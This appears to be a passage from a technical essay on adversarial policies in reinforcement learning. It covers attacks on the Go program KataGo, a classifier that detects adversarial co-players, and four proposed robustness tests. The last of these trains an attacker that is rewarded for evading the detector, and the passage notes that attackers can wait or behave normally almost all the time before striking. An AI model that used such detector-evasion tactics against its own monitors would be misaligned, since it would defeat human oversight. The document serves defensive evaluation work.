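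Two events in the summer of 2026 show the difference between beating KataGo by skill and beating it by exploiting a weakness. In July, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, faced KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) says that Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, mainly by protecting that lead. He went on to win the series, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes him as the first human to do so. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people without such strength could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing in a confused, weak-looking way. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim that this can work even when the program gets a nine-stone head start.

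Ke's remark is an anecdote from a livestream and doesn't identify the networks or give win rates, though it fits what Tseng and colleagues found. Researchers could settle the question by training new attackers against the 2026 networks, with a stated amount of computation, and reporting how often they win.

The problem also occurs outside Go and simulated robots. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments with several parties, where the attacker controls nominally neutral agents. Simple retraining didn't defend well there either, and robustness collapsed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

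### Recognising an attacker from its behaviour

If these attackers behave so strangely, an agent might be able to recognise and ignore them. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, tested this idea in the penalty-kick game. The agent was the kicker, and the goalkeepers were three of Gleave's attackers and three normal players.

The researchers recorded what the kicker observed and how the units in its network responded, then trained classifiers on this data to tell whether the goalkeeper was an attacker. Given a single time step, the best classifier was right about 71% of the time. An LSTM that received the whole episode was right about 98% of the time.

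For use during play, the LSTM makes a new prediction at every step, and the agent averages the most recent ones. It decides only when the average is close enough to 0 (attacker) or 1 (normal). If it decides that the goalkeeper is an attacker, it masks the goalkeeper's position for the rest of the episode. When the classifier used the kicker's observations, the results were:

| True goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
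|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |

The kickers' average win rate against attackers rose from 55.3% to 72.1%. In the most vulnerable pairing, it rose from 24.8% to 58.8%. Classifying the network's responses instead gave almost the same average, 72.5%, but mistook 2.6% of normal goalkeepers for attackers. At that rate, if only one goalkeeper in a thousand were an attacker, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

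A longer workshop version, *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, includes a test with a goalkeeper that moved at random. The classifiers could tell normal play from random play and attacks, but struggled to tell the last two apart. They had probably learned to recognise abnormal behaviour rather than hostility. Caulfield Curley and colleagues consider this confusion harmless, since a kicker can safely ignore a random goalkeeper. In a team it could do harm, because a broken or unusual partner would look like an attacker.

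The detector was tested only on attackers that weren't trying to evade it, and the same three attackers supplied the training and test episodes. The 98% therefore describes only familiar attackers that had no reason to look normal. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest, as future work, penalising the attacker whenever a classifier can tell it from a normal player. An attacker also has a reason to wait before attacking, because the agent treats its first confident decision as final. With observations, the agent typically cleared a normal goalkeeper about a third of the way through an episode. A safer detector would keep checking until the end of the episode.

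### Test 1: unseen co-players

These results suggest four tests, ordered from least to most demanding. The designer should first freeze the agent's weights, but let whatever normally adapts during an episode, such as its hidden state or belief, keep updating.

The first test pairs the agent with co-players from outside the training pool. These should be of a different kind, such as agents trained by another method or hand-written policies, because agents trained by the same method with new random seeds may behave much like those in the pool. The designer should also include harmless co-players that behave oddly, and divide the agent's return with each co-player by the return a best response to that co-player would earn.

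An agent fails if its score drops sharply with some co-players, even if its average stays high, or if it treats unusual but harmless ones as attackers. Comparing the agent with a version with its co-player embedding blanked helps locate the fault. If the blanked version does better, the co-player model is making the policy worse.

Passing this test shows that the agent can cope with varied co-players, and KataGo would pass it easily. But none of these co-players chose its behaviour to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so the result is almost no evidence of how the agent would do against an attacker.

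### Test 2: a change of co-player within an episode

The second test replaces the agent's co-player partway through an episode, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did in Overcooked, but at a random time. For an agent that may meet attackers, the most important swap is from a partner to an attacker, but the designer should also test the reverse. The control is an episode in which the agent plays with the second co-player from the start.

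One sign of failure is that the agent keeps responding as if the original co-player were still there. This can happen when the agent tracks an explicit belief about its co-player's type but assumes that types never change. Suppose good behaviour has brought the odds of hostility down to 1 in 1,000, and each hostile action doubles them. The agent then needs to see ten hostile actions to reach even odds. If the update allows a 1% chance at every step that a harmless co-player turns hostile, the odds never fall so low, and five or six actions are enough. The opposite failure is abandoning a loyal partner after one mistake, so the test also needs some episodes with mistakes but no swap.

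Passing the test shows that the agent can revise its view when the new co-player behaves differently straight away. But an attacker could choose a moment when the agent has no time left to react, or keep imitating the old partner for a while.

### Test 3: a fresh attacker against the frozen agent

In the third test, the designer trains a new attacker to do as much damage as possible to the frozen agent. One attacker is not enough, as the three seemingly robust versions of KataGo showed. The designer should train several attackers from different starting points, including random weights and any earlier attackers that worked. If they can't make progress, the designer should train them first against weaker versions of the agent.

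The attackers also need tuning for the agent being tested. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 configurations of one attack method against six defended agents. The strongest 5% of configurations against one agent overlapped little with the strongest against another. An attacker tuned on a baseline may therefore make the designer's own agent look better than it is. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster search that can supplement this training. It looks for situations where an agent plays badly and doesn't require training an attacker.

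An agent fails most clearly when it loses heavily to an attacker that plays badly against everyone else. Such a loss points to a specific weakness in the agent, whereas an attacker that beats all opponents may just be a better player. Hiding the attacker from the agent then shows whether the weakness lies in how the agent interprets other players' behaviour. In games that are not zero-sum, some loss may be unavoidable because even the best policy can be exploitable. In these games, the designer needs to compare the agent with one trained against the same attacker.

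If the agent fails, the designer can retrain it, but then has to repeat the test with new attackers. The old attackers are useful only for checking that a repaired weakness hasn't come back.

Passing the test shows only that these attackers, with this much computation, found no way to beat the agent. A report of the test should give the computation used for the attack as a share of that used to train the agent, as Tseng and colleagues did. Finding no successful attack at 5% is a much weaker result than finding none at 100%.

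### Test 4: an attacker rewarded for looking normal

The last test repeats the third with a different reward. Let D(τ_t) be the probability that a detector assigns to the co-player being hostile, given its behaviour so far. The attacker maximises the expected sum of

R − λ D(τ_t),

where R is its ordinary reward for doing damage and λ sets how much it cares about being noticed. The detector can be the agent's own belief or, if it has none, a classifier trained on its hidden states. With λ = 0 this is the third test again. The designer should try several larger values and record the damage and the detection rate for each. Kazari and Dán's DYN attackers made a similar trade-off.

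The agent fails if some value of λ lowers the detection rate to the false-alarm rate while damage stays high. If damage falls along with detections, the detector is useful even when it raises no alarm, because it forces the attacker to hold back. Training a second detector on the new attacker's behaviour is also worthwhile. If it catches the attacker when the first detector doesn't, the attacker has learned to fool the first detector but still doesn't behave normally.

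Passing this test has all the limits of passing the third, and one more. The attacker trains on average reward, which does little to steer it towards a plan that behaves normally in 999 episodes and does serious harm in one. Even if it found such a plan, the harm would be hard to see in the average results. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* recommends reporting CVaR, the average over the worst X% of outcomes for a chosen X. If a single large loss is unacceptable, X has to be very small, and the test needs enough episodes for that X% to contain enough outcomes to average.
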